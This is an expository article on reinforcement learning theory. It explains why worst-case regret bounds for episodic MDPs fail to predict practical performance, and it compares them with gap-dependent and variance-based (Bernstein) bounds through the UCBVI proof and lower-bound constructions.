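# Instance-dependent bounds in episodic reinforcement learning, and why worst-case guarantees fail to predict practical performance

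## Episodes, regret and two kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward over time. In the episodic version, the task restarts after a fixed number of steps. Theorists usually judge an algorithm by its regret, the expected reward it loses by not playing the best strategy from the start. The standard theorem gives an upper bound on regret that holds for every problem with a given number of states, actions and steps, including the hardest.

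These worst-case bounds are a poor guide to practical performance. Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, observed that algorithms do much better in practice than the bounds predict. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, called the bounds "overly pessimistic" and pointed out that they do not show which features of a problem a learner could exploit. For example, the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway offer three actions per step, and the worst case for a non-random problem of that length is more than $10^{25}$ steps of play. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, found that PPO and DQN, two widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms, each solve it in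 under 1.5 million steps. The same algorithms fail completely on some other tasks, and tasks of similar size vary widely in difficulty.

### The decision problem

The formal object is an episodic Markov decision process, or MDP. It has $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. At step $h$ the learner sees the current state $s$, picks an action $a$, and receives a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The problem then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state, action and step and on nothing earlier. After $H$ steps the episode ends and a new one begins from a start state. The learner knows the lists of states and actions and the episode length, and has to find out the transition probabilities by playing. (Many papers let it know the rewards too.)

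A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for each state at each step. Its value $V^\pi_h(s)$ is the reward it collects on average from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in $s$. $Q^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the same average when the learner first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$. For the best policy theorists write $V^*$ and $Q^*$, and the two determine each other through the Bellman equations:

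$$Q^*_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*_{h+1}(s'), \qquad V^*_h(s) = \max_a Q^*_h(s,a),$$

with $V^*_{H+1}=0$, since no reward follows the last step. Anyone who knew $P$ could fill in these values backwards from the last step and read off the best action everywhere. The learner's difficulty is entirely that it does not know $P$.

As a running example, take a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode. A policy specifies an action for each state and step, 50 in all, so there are $2^{50}$ policies, about a million billion. That is too many to try one by one, but solving the Bellman equations requires computing only 100 values of $Q^*$. No policy can collect a total reward of more than 5 in an episode.

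### Regret, gaps and sample complexity

Suppose the learner plays $K$ episodes, using policy $\pi^k$ in episode $k$ from start state $s^k_1$. Its regret is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^*_1(s^k_1) - V^{\pi^k}_1(s^k_1)\right).$$

In the running example the loss is at most 5 per episode, so regret after 10,000 episodes cannot exceed 50,000. Any bound above that figure is vacuous because it holds even for a learner that never learns. In general the limit is $HK$, which equals the total number of steps $T$.

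The suboptimality gap of an action measures what a single mistake costs:

$$\Delta_h(s,a) = V^*_h(s) - Q^*_h(s,a).$$

The gap of an action $a$ is the loss from taking $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards, and it can differ a lot from the immediate loss of reward. If one action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with value 0, while another gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with value 4, the first action has a gap of 3.

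Regret is made up of gaps and nothing else. In state $s$ at step 1 the learner takes some action $a$, and its expected loss over the episode splits in two:

$$V^*_1(s) - V^\pi_1(s) = \left[V^*_1(s) - Q^*_1(s,a)\right] + \left[Q^*_1(s,a) - Q^\pi_1(s,a)\right].$$

The left bracket is the gap of $a$. In the right bracket the immediate rewards cancel, which leaves the average of $V^*_2(s') - V^\pi_2(s')$ over next states. That is the original quantity one step later, so the same split applies again, down to step $H$. Adding up over episodes gives

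$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}(K)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h,s,a}\Delta_h(s,a)\,N_h(s,a)\Big],$$

where $N_h(s,a)$ counts how often the learner took $a$ in $s$ at step $h$. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025), in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*, prove this identity and note that it holds for any learning algorithm. An action with gap 0.5 that the learner takes 200 times adds 100 to the regret, whatever the algorithm's reasons for taking it.

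In some applications, reward lost during learning does not matter. A company that trains a controller in simulation, for example, wants a good controller at the end, after as few episodes as possible. This task is called policy identification, and its performance measure is sample complexity. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, let the learner decide when to stop and then name a policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that policy must fall short of the best by less than $\varepsilon$. The sample complexity is the number of episodes before the learner stops. Other authors use the term for different counts, such as the number of episodes in which the learner's policy falls short of the best by more than $\varepsilon$. Laidlaw and colleagues count the steps until an algorithm has an even chance of returning an exactly optimal policy.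 Conserva and Rauber (2022) explain in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* that a learner can explore more aggressively when its mistakes are not penalized, so results about regret and identification need not agree on which problems are hard.

### Rules that change with the step

An MDP is time-homogeneous if its transition probabilities and rewards are the same at every step, and time-inhomogeneous if they may differ from step to step. This distinction changes the worst-case rate by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best achievable regret on the hardest problem is $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ in the homogeneous case and $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ in the inhomogeneous one. In the running example, these are about 2,240 and 5,000 after 10,000 episodes. Domingues and colleagues write $T$ for the number of episodes, while most other papers use it for the number of steps, and converting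 between the two can also add or remove a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

To see where the factor comes from, we can turn an inhomogeneous problem into a homogeneous one by attaching the step number to the state. "State 3 at step 2" and "state 3 at step 4" become separate states, so the running example grows from 10 states to 50, and $HS$ replaces $S$ under the root.

The factor is real, and the problems that Domingues and colleagues built to prove it also show what a "hardest problem" looks like. The learner starts in a waiting state, where it can stay for a while without losing reward. When it leaves, it moves down a tree to a leaf and takes an action there. That action leads with probability one half to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step from a fixed step near the end of the waiting period onwards, and otherwise to a bad state that gives no reward. Exactly one combination of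 leaf, action and step makes the good state slightly more likely. With ten states and two actions, the tree has seven nodes, four of them leaves, and the proof needs episodes of at least nine steps. The learner must search about $HSA$ nearly identical combinations for a reward of order $H$. If the transition probabilities could not change with the step, the learner would not need to search for the right step, and only about $SA$ combinations would remain.

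For policy identification, the corresponding rates for the hardest problem are $H^2SA\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ and $H^3SA\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. In the running example, with a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, these come to roughly 150,000 and 750,000 episodes, ignoring constants.

*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithm whose expected worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ with no extra logarithmic factors, once $K$ is large enough. This matches the lower bound up to a constant. It doesn't explain why worst-case guarantees fail to predict practical performance, because the bound depends only on the size of the problem and the number of episodes.

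### Two guarantees for a two-armed bandit

A bound that depends only on $S$, $A$, $H$ and $K$ is a worst-case, or minimax, bound. An instance-dependent, or problem-dependent, bound also depends on some other property of the specific problem, such as its gaps. The smallest setting that shows the difference is the two-armed bandit, an MDP with one state and one step. In each round, the learner pulls one of two arms and gets a random reward. One arm's mean reward is higher than the other's by a gap $\Delta$.

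The average of $n$ rewards is off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the learner needs about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls of the worse arm to see that it is worse. A wrong choice loses more reward over a longer run, so the learner also needs more confidence, which multiplies the number of pulls by about $\log K$. Each pull of the worse arm loses $\Delta$, so the regret is about $\log K/\Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.2$ and a million rounds, the learner pulls the worse arm about 345 times and loses about 70.

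The worst-case rate is $\sqrt{AK}$, which is about 1,400 for two arms and a million rounds. The worst case occurs when the gap is about $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.001 here. A gap that small is barely detectable in a million rounds, so the learner may choose the wrong arm half the time. The learner detects larger gaps sooner, and smaller ones add little regret even if it never detects them. The table ignores constants.

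| Gap | Loss from always pulling the worse arm | Worst-case rate $\sqrt{AK}$ | Gap-dependent rate $\log K/\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200,000 | 1,414 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,414 | 1,382 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,414 | 13,816 |

At a gap of 0.2, the worst-case rate is twenty times the gap-dependent rate, and the difference grows with time. After a hundred million rounds, the worst-case rate gives 14,142 and the gap-dependent rate gives 92. At a gap of 0.01, the two rates are about the same. At 0.001, the gap-dependent rate is useless because it is nearly fourteen times the greatest possible loss. Instance-dependent bounds are therefore not always better, and the useful guarantee is whichever bound is smaller.

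The last row also shows how regret and identification differ. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a gap of 0.001, either arm is an acceptable answer, so identification requires no learning. Conserva and Rauber make the same point about MDPs. Small gaps inflate the gap-dependent regret bounds, but a near-optimal policy is easy to find when every gap is small.

An MDP has a gap for every state, action and step, but many bounds use only the smallest positive one, $\Delta_{\min}$. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) motivate *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* with the observation that algorithms often beat their worst-case guarantees when the best action in each state is clearly better than the others. Gaps plausibly explain part of why worst-case guarantees fail to predict practical performance, but whether they explain most of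 it is an empirical question.

### What it would mean to predict performance

An algorithm can do far better than its upper bound without contradicting it. Predicting performance is a stronger requirement for a bound, and people mean different things by it. Laidlaw and colleagues made several of these meanings measurable for bounds on the number of steps an algorithm needs to find an optimal policy.

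The most obvious test of a bound is whether it has the right order of magnitude. They divide the bound by the measured number of steps (or the reverse, if the bound is smaller) and take the median over many problems. A median ratio of 10 means that half of the bounds were within a factor of ten of the truth. A bound could fail this test badly and still rank problems correctly from easy to hard, which they measure by rank correlation. Often a practitioner only wants to know whether the algorithm will solve the task within the available budget, which was five million steps in their experiments. Sometimes the useful question is how a change to the problem will affect learning. Reward shaping, for instance, adds intermediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged but may make it much easier to find. With a predictive theory, we should be able to tell beforehand when shaping will help, and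 by roughly how much.

A bound can rank problems by difficulty without estimating regret accurately, and vice versa. If a bound is exactly a million times too large on every problem, it still ranks them perfectly. A bound that gives every problem the same middling value may be close in the typical case, but it can't rank them. Worst-case bounds can't rank problems of the same size, because they give them all the same value. For example, reward shaping changes the rewards but not $S$, $A$ or $H$, so it leaves a worst-case bound unchanged.

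Most regret theorems concern algorithms that explore deliberately, by raising their value estimates for unfamiliar states and actions and then acting on those estimates, an approach called optimism. PPO and DQN explore largely at random, so a bound that is accurate for the algorithm in the theorem can be wrong for them.

### Early logarithmic bounds

Instance-dependent bounds for MDPs predate most worst-case bounds. The early work dealt with problems that never restart, where regret is the gap between the learner's total reward over $T$ steps and what the best policy would earn. Burnetas and Katehakis (1997), in *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, described policies whose regret grows like $\log T$, at the best possible rate. They assumed irreducibility, meaning that the learner eventually reaches every state from every other whatever policy it follows. Their method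 also required advance knowledge of which transitions were possible. Tewari and Bartlett (2008), in *Optimistic Linear Programming gives Logarithmic Regret for Irreducible MDPs*, removed that last requirement and simplified the computation, but with a larger constant in front of the logarithm.

Both results are asymptotic, describing the ratio of regret to $\log T$ as $T$ goes to infinity. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, remark that such bounds hide an additive term exponential in the number of states. A guarantee of this form can therefore be correct without applying to any run of practical length.

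Auer and Ortner (2007), in *Logarithmic Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning*, had by then proved a logarithmic bound valid at every finite $T$. It still required every policy to reach every state, and it contained $S^5$, the inverse square of a gap, and a mixing time, which is the longest average time any policy takes to get from one state to another. Jaksch and colleagues replaced the mixing time with the diameter $D$, the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart, under the policy that makes that trip fastest. Some such quantity is unavoidable when the problem never restarts, because a learner that enters a bad region may need $D$ steps to get out. Their algorithm has regret of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$ up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ on every problem.

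Their gap-dependent bound has the leading term $34^2D^2S^2A\log T/g$, where $g$ is the difference in average reward between the best policy and the next best. With ten states, two actions, a diameter of 5 and $g=0.1$, the bound is vacuous until $T$ passes about 1.2 billion steps. The diameter can also be arbitrarily large for reasons that have little to do with how hard it is to earn reward. For example, one worthless state that the learner can enter only with probability one in a thousand per attempt raises $D$ to around a thousand.

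Episodes remove this problem because the learner restarts after at most $H$ steps whatever it has done, so the known quantity $H$ can replace the diameter. In 2019, Simchowitz and Jamieson used this to prove a logarithmic bound for episodic problems that holds for any number of episodes and contains no diameter or mixing time.

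## How a worst-case regret bound is derived

Many worst-case bounds for episodic problems build on the algorithm UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) introduced it and proved the first regret bound that matches the lower bound for episodic problems, up to logarithmic factors, once the run is long enough. A simplified version of the proof is short and shows where the details of a problem drop out of the bound, leaving only $S$, $A$, $H$ and $K$.

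### The algorithm

Exploring at random can take extremely long. Jamieson's *Lecture 4*, from a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, shows this with a problem that works like a combination lock. At each step, one action is correct and takes the learner to the next state. Any other action sends it to a dead state, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The only reward is 1, for the correct action at the last step. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps, a learner that picks actions at random gets this reward with probability $A^{-H}$. With 2 actions and 50 steps, it needs about $10^{15}$ episodes on average to get the reward once.

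With UCBVI, the learner favours actions it has rarely tried. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step, $n_h(s,a)$, and which states came next.
2. It estimates the transition probabilities from these counts. If an action led to state $s'$ in 3 of 10 tries, the estimate $\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)$ is 0.3.
3. It computes a bonus $b_h(s,a)$ that shrinks as the count grows.
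4. It plans backwards from the last step, as if the estimates were correct and the bonuses were extra reward.

It then plays the episode greedily, taking the action with the highest estimated value in every state. The formulas for the bonus and the planning are

$$b_h(s,a) = H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KHSA/\delta)}{2\,n_h(s,a)}},$$

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{H,\; r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s') + b_h(s,a)\Big\}, \qquad \hat V_h(s)=\max_a \hat Q_h(s,a),$$

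where $\delta$ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail. This is Jamieson's version, for problems whose rules may change with the step. Azar and colleagues assumed that the rules stay the same, so their learner pools its counts over all steps. In both versions the learner knows the rewards.

In the running example, with 10,000 episodes and $\delta=0.05$, the bonus is about $14.8/\sqrt n$. An action the learner has tried eight times or fewer therefore gets the highest possible estimate, 5, whatever happened on those tries. After 100 tries the bonus is about 1.5, and after 10,000 it is about 0.15.

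If a learner acts on a raised estimate that is close to the truth, it plays well. If the estimate is much too high, the learner has rarely tried some action along the way and will now learn more about it. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the idea of acting on raised estimates goes back to two older algorithms, E³ and R-max, and entered the study of regret with the algorithm of Jaksch, Ortner and Auer.

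### From optimism to a sum of bonuses

The only unknown in the Bellman equations is the average of $V^*_{h+1}$ over the possible next states. $PV$ denotes the average of a function $V$ under the true transition probabilities, and $\hat PV$ denotes its average under the estimates. After $n$ visits, $\hat PV^*_{h+1}$ is the mean of $n$ observed values, each between 0 and $H$. By Hoeffding's inequality, such a mean is off by more than $H\sqrt{\log(2/p)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $p$. There are $KHSA$ combinations of episode, step, state and action, so setting $p=\delta/(KHSA)$ keeps the chance of any failure to at most $\delta$. With this $p$, the error bound is the bonus above.

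Suppose from here on that no failure occurs. Then the learner's estimates are never too low. After the last step both $\hat V$ and $V^*$ are zero. If $\hat V_{h+1}$ is at least $V^*_{h+1}$ in every state, then

$$r_h + \hat P\hat V_{h+1} + b_h \;\ge\; r_h + \hat PV^*_{h+1} + b_h \;\ge\; r_h + PV^*_{h+1} = Q^*_h,$$

because the bonus covers the estimation error. So $\hat V_h$ is at least $V^*_h$ as well, and the same reasoning carries back to step 1.

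This makes it possible to bound the regret without knowing $V^*$. If the learner plays policy $\pi$, its loss in the episode is $V^*_1 - V^\pi_1$, which is at most $\hat V_1 - V^\pi_1$. That is the difference between what the learner expected to earn and what its policy earns on average. At any state on the path, with $a$ the action the learner takes,

$$\hat V_h - V^\pi_h \;\le\; b_h + (\hat P-P)V^*_{h+1} + (\hat P-P)(\hat V_{h+1}-V^*_{h+1}) + P(\hat V_{h+1}-V^\pi_{h+1}).$$

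The reward $r_h$ appears in both $\hat V_h$ and $V^\pi_h$ and cancels. The term $(\hat P-P)V^*_{h+1}$ is the estimation error, which is at most another $b_h$. The last term is the quantity on the left one step later, averaged over the states the learner actually reaches. Applying the inequality again at each later step gives the sum of $2b_h$ along the path, plus the contributions of the remaining term, $(\hat P-P)(\hat V_{h+1}-V^*_{h+1})$, at each step.

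That term is the hard part of the full proof because $\hat V_{h+1}$ depends on the same data as $\hat P$, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly. A crude remedy is to bound the error for every possible value function at once, which multiplies the final bound by about $\sqrt S$. Azar and colleagues avoided this factor by using the fact that the term is a product of two errors that both shrink with data. They showed that it is at most $1/H$ times the next step's excess, plus a remainder of order $1/n$. The $1/H$ compounds over the episode to a factor below $e$, and the remainders add up to a burn-in term that grows only logarithmically with $K$.

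The burn-in term can still be large. The remainder on each visit is about $SH^2/n$, and these remainders add up to about $S^2AH^3$ over all steps, states and actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the running example this is 25,000, or half the maximum possible regret after 10,000 episodes. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a modified algorithm with no burn-in.

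### Adding up the bonuses

What remains is to add up the bonuses over all $K$ episodes. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, a bonus is $H/\sqrt n$. If the learner takes an action in a given state and step $N$ times during the run, those visits contribute $H$ times

$$1+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}+\dots+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\;\le\;2\sqrt N.$$

For 100 visits the sum is 18.6 and the bound is 20. There are $HSA$ triples of step, state and action, and the learner makes $HK$ visits in total. The proof does not know how the learner divides its visits among the triples, so it uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which covers every possible division:

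$$\sum_{h,s,a}\sqrt{N_h(s,a)} \;\le\; \sqrt{HSA}\,\sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a}N_h(s,a)} \;=\; \sqrt{HSA\cdot HK} \;=\; H\sqrt{SAK}.$$

Multiplying by the $H$ in the bonus gives the worst-case bound, $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$.

In the running example this is about $112\sqrt K$, or about 11,200 after 10,000 episodes, when the greatest possible regret is 50,000. The bound is vacuous until $K$ exceeds $H^2SA$, which is 500 episodes. These figures leave out a factor of 4 and the logarithm. With both included, the bound is vacuous until about 78,000 episodes.

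The best achievable rate, $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt H$ and equals $50\sqrt K$ here. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how bonuses that depend on the variance of the next state's value achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm of Zamir and colleagues removes those factors. If the rules are the same at every step, the learner can pool its visits across steps, so only $SA$ state-action pairs share the $HK$ visits. The same calculation then gives $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAK}$, the leading term in Azar and colleagues' theorem for the simple bonus.

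### Where the problem drops out

Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance of $V^*$ at the next state and uses only the fact that $V^*$ lies between 0 and $H$. Suppose that in the running example, all the states an action can lead to have values between 2 and 2.5. The range is then a tenth of what the bonus allows for, so the learner needs a hundredth as many visits to estimate the average next-state value equally well. If the action always leads to the same state, one visit is enough to learn the transition, but the bonus after 100 visits is still 1.5. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus is loose for this reason.

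**The bound treats visits as evenly spread.** The Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact only if the learner visits every triple equally often. A learner that has found a good policy mostly visits the triples that policy reaches. In a version of the running example without randomness, the best policy passes through the same five states in every episode. If the learner follows it for 10,000 episodes, the sum of $\sqrt N$ is 500, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is about 2,240.

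**The bound adds a bonus for every visit, even when the learner takes a best action.** Regret is exactly the sum of gaps times visits, so best actions add nothing to it. The learner that plays perfectly for 10,000 episodes has zero regret, but its bonuses still add up to about 5,000. Simchowitz and Jamieson contrast these two sums and explain why proofs tend to use the bonuses. Showing that a learner stops taking a bad action requires knowing how accurate its estimates are for all the states that may come later, some of which it may have rarely visited.

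The sum runs over all triples, including those the learner never reaches. Adding 30 states that can be reached only by taking one obviously bad first action raises $S$ from 10 to 40 and doubles the bound. In practice the learner would stop entering those states once it learned that the first action was bad.

The rewards cancel in the recursion, so the bound does not depend on them. It is therefore the same for a problem where every action gives a reward of 1, so regret is always zero, and for one where the only reward comes after a long sequence of correct actions.

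The oversized bonus is part of the algorithm and makes the learner explore more than it needs to. The other losses occur only in the proof, so UCBVI may do far better than the bound on a favourable problem without any change to the algorithm. Simchowitz and Jamieson's analysis supports this because, although developed for their own algorithm, it also gives gap-dependent bounds for earlier optimistic algorithms, including UCBVI, with at most minor changes to the bonuses.

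### Why the hardest problem changes with K

Domingues and colleagues show that a better proof could lower the worst-case bound by at most a factor of $\sqrt H$ and the logarithms. In their tree problem, one combination of leaf, action and step leads to the good state with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$, and the others do so with probability $1/2$. With 10 states, 2 actions and the minimum of 9 steps, there are 24 combinations, and reaching the good state gives a total reward of 3.

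The proof compares this problem with a reference problem in which all 24 combinations are equally good. In the reference problem, the learner tries the average combination $K/24$ times. Telling a probability of $1/2+\varepsilon$ from one of $1/2$ takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough that $K/24$ tries are too few, the learner behaves almost the same way in both problems, so it rarely picks at least one of the combinations even when that combination is the best. Each episode in which it picks a different one adds $3\varepsilon$ to the regret.

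As in the two-armed bandit, the most damaging advantage is one that is barely too small to detect, here about $\sqrt{HSA/K}$. A mistake then costs about $H\varepsilon$ in most of the $K$ episodes, which gives a regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. The theorem holds for every algorithm once $K$ is at least $HSA$, with a constant of about 1/118. Their argument gives these figures for the 24 combinations:

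| Episodes $K$ | Most damaging advantage $\varepsilon$ | Loss per mistake | Regret is at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.05 | 240 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0017 | 0.005 | 2,400 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00017 | 0.0005 | 24,000 |

Each row describes a different problem. As $K$ grows, the good combination becomes harder to find and matters less. In the bottom row, a learner that chooses at random earns about 1.5 per episode, and the best policy earns 0.0005 more, which few people would run a hundred million episodes to gain.

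If we keep $\varepsilon$ at 0.017 and let $K$ grow, the learner eventually identifies the best combination and mostly sticks to it, so its regret then grows like $\log K$. Between a hundred million and a trillion episodes, $\log K$ rises by half, while $\sqrt K$ rises a hundredfold. Simchowitz and Jamieson proved logarithmic growth on any fixed problem for an optimistic algorithm that estimates transition probabilities. *Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret* (2020) extends this to an algorithm that keeps only value estimates, with expected regret of order $H^6SA\log(SAT)/\Delta_{\min}$.

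The two results do not conflict, because they put "for every" and "there is" in a different order:

- For every algorithm and every large enough $K$, there is a problem on which the regret is at least of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$.
- There is an algorithm such that, for every problem, there is a constant $C$ with expected regret at most $C\log K$ for every $K\ge 2$.

The constant $C$ depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. The tree has about $HSA$ combinations. The learner needs about $\log K/\varepsilon^2$ tries to rule each one out, and each try loses about $H\varepsilon$, so the regret is about $H^2SA\log K/\varepsilon$. The most damaging advantage is $\varepsilon=\sqrt{HSA/K}$, which makes the regret about $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ times a logarithm. The square root of $K$ appears because this $\varepsilon$ depends on $K$, so each $K$ has a different worst-case problem.

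Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the lower bound in terms of a learner that starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible problems. Choosing the lucky combination at random turns the tree into such a prior, and no algorithm can beat the $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ rate on average over it. They add that not every prior is hard. Whether the worst-case rate is informative about an application therefore depends on whether its problems resemble draws from this family, in which many options are nearly identical and one is better by a barely detectable amount.

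### What the bound is useful for

The worst-case bound limits regret on the hardest problem of a given size, which is sometimes what one needs. Theorists can compare it with the lower bound to see when to stop looking for a better general-purpose rate. For long runs, UCBVI with variance-based bonuses already matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so any substantially better guarantee has to use some property of the problem beyond its size.

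It also gives a guarantee to someone who knows only the problem's size. Jamieson shows how to turn a regret bound into a policy by choosing at random one of the $K$ policies the learner played. Its expected shortfall is the average regret per episode. In the running example, ignoring constants and logarithms, the simple bound guarantees an expected shortfall of at most 0.1 after 1.25 million episodes, and the sharp rate guarantees it after 250,000.

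Finally, the bound rules out a learning time that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The 50-step combination lock has 51 states, counting the dead one. By the simple bound, UCBVI's average loss there falls below one half after about 2.6 billion episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Random play needs about 400,000 times as many to see one reward. But a learner that knew the lock was deterministic could open it in fewer than 200 episodes by trying each of the 198 reachable combinations of step, state and action once.

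## Bounds that depend on the variance of returns

The simple UCBVI bonus shrinks at the same slow rate however much the next state's value varies. A bonus based on the variance of that value shrinks faster when the variance is small, and it improves the worst-case regret to the best achievable rate.

### Bernstein bonuses

Bernstein's inequality limits the error of an average using the variance of the observations as well as their range. Suppose $n$ independent observations lie between 0 and $H$ and have variance $\sigma^2$. Then, except with probability $p$, their average differs from the true mean by at most

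$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\log(2/p)}{n}}+\frac{H\log(2/p)}{n}.$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ of a quantity between 0 and $H$ is at most $H^2/4$. At that maximum, the square-root term equals Hoeffding's bound, and for smaller variances it shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$. The range $H$ appears only in the other term, which shrinks like $1/n$.

Take again the action whose possible next states all have values between 2 and 2.5. The variance is then at most 0.0625. With 10,000 episodes and $\delta=0.05$, the two bonuses compare as follows:

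| Tries | Hoeffding bonus | Bernstein bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.024 |

The Bernstein bonus is larger for about the first 40 tries because its $1/n$ term starts out large. After that it is smaller, by a factor of six at 10,000 tries.

The learner knows neither $\sigma^2$ nor $V^*$, so it has to estimate both. A version of Bernstein's inequality allows the sample variance in place of $\sigma^2$, with slightly larger constants. Replacing $V^*$ with the learner's estimates $\hat V$ is riskier. At the start every estimate is 5, so the estimated variance is zero even if the true values range from 0 to 4. Algorithms with Bernstein bonuses differ mainly in how they guard against underestimating the variance in this way.

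Azar and colleagues add a very cautious correction to the bonus to cover possible error in the estimated variance. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) reduced its constants in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, but in the running example their correction still equals $10/\sqrt n$ until the next states have had almost three billion visits each. In any realistic run, then, this bonus does not vanish when the variance does, though it is still far below their Hoeffding bonus of about $200/\sqrt n$ for the same problem.

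MVP (monotonic value propagation), the algorithm that *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* modified to remove the burn-in, needs no correction. Overestimating a next state's value may shrink the estimated variance, but it also raises the estimated average, which always makes up for the smaller variance term if the constants in the bonus are suitable. MVP also updates its estimates for an action only when the number of tries has doubled, so in 10,000 episodes it updates them at most 14 times for each combination of state, action and step.

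### The law of total variance

A Bernstein bonus helps even in the worst case. The next state's value can have variance $H^2/4$ at a single step, but not at every step of an episode, because the variances along an episode add up, on average, to the variance of the total reward.

To prove this, fix a policy $\pi$ and follow it for one episode. At step $h$, the forecast of the episode's total reward is the reward so far plus the average reward still to come:

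$$M_h = r_1+\dots+r_{h-1}+V^\pi_h(s_h).$$

$M_1$ is the value of the start state, and $M_{H+1}$ is the total reward the learner actually earned. Since $V^\pi_h(s_h)$ equals $r_h$ plus the average of $V^\pi_{h+1}$ over next states, the forecast changes at step $h$ by

$$D_h = M_{h+1}-M_h = V^\pi_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-(P_hV^\pi_{h+1})(s_h,a_h).$$

$D_h$ is the value of the state the learner reached minus the average value of the states it might have reached. Given what happened earlier, $D_h$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma_h^2$, the variance of the next state's value.

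The total reward differs from its mean by $D_1+\dots+D_H$. Squaring this sum gives the squares $D_h^2$ and products $D_iD_j$ with $i<j$. By step $j$ the value of $D_i$ is already fixed, and $D_j$ is still zero on average, so each product averages to zero. Only the squares remain:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^H r_h\Big) = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H \sigma_h^2\Big].$$

The total reward lies between 0 and $H$, so both sides are at most $H^2/4$. Bounding each step separately would give $H^3/4$. In the running example, the two bounds are 6.25 and 31.25.

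For example, suppose the first transition decides, with equal probability, whether the learner earns 1 at each of the four remaining steps or nothing. The next state's value is then 4 or 0, so its variance is 4, and no randomness remains afterwards. If a separate fair coin flip decides each of the four rewards instead, the variance of the next state's value is 0.25 at each step before the last, and these variances sum to 1.

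It remains to add up the bonuses over all episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main part of the bonus in episode $k$ at step $h$ is $\sigma_{k,h}/\sqrt{n_{k,h}}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the variances from the counts:

$$\sum_{k,h}\frac{\sigma_{k,h}}{\sqrt{n_{k,h}}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\sigma_{k,h}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\frac1{n_{k,h}}}.$$

For each combination of step, state and action, the sum of $1/n$ is $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$, which grows only like $\log K$. There are $HSA$ combinations, so the right-hand root is about $\sqrt{HSA}$. By the law of total variance, the variances add up to about $H^2$ per episode, or $KH^2$ in all. The product is

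$$\sqrt{KH^2\cdot HSA}=\sqrt{H^3SAK}.$$

The simple bonus in effect assigns a variance of $H^2$ to each of the $HK$ visits. This gives $H^3K$ under the root instead of $H^2K$, so the final bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

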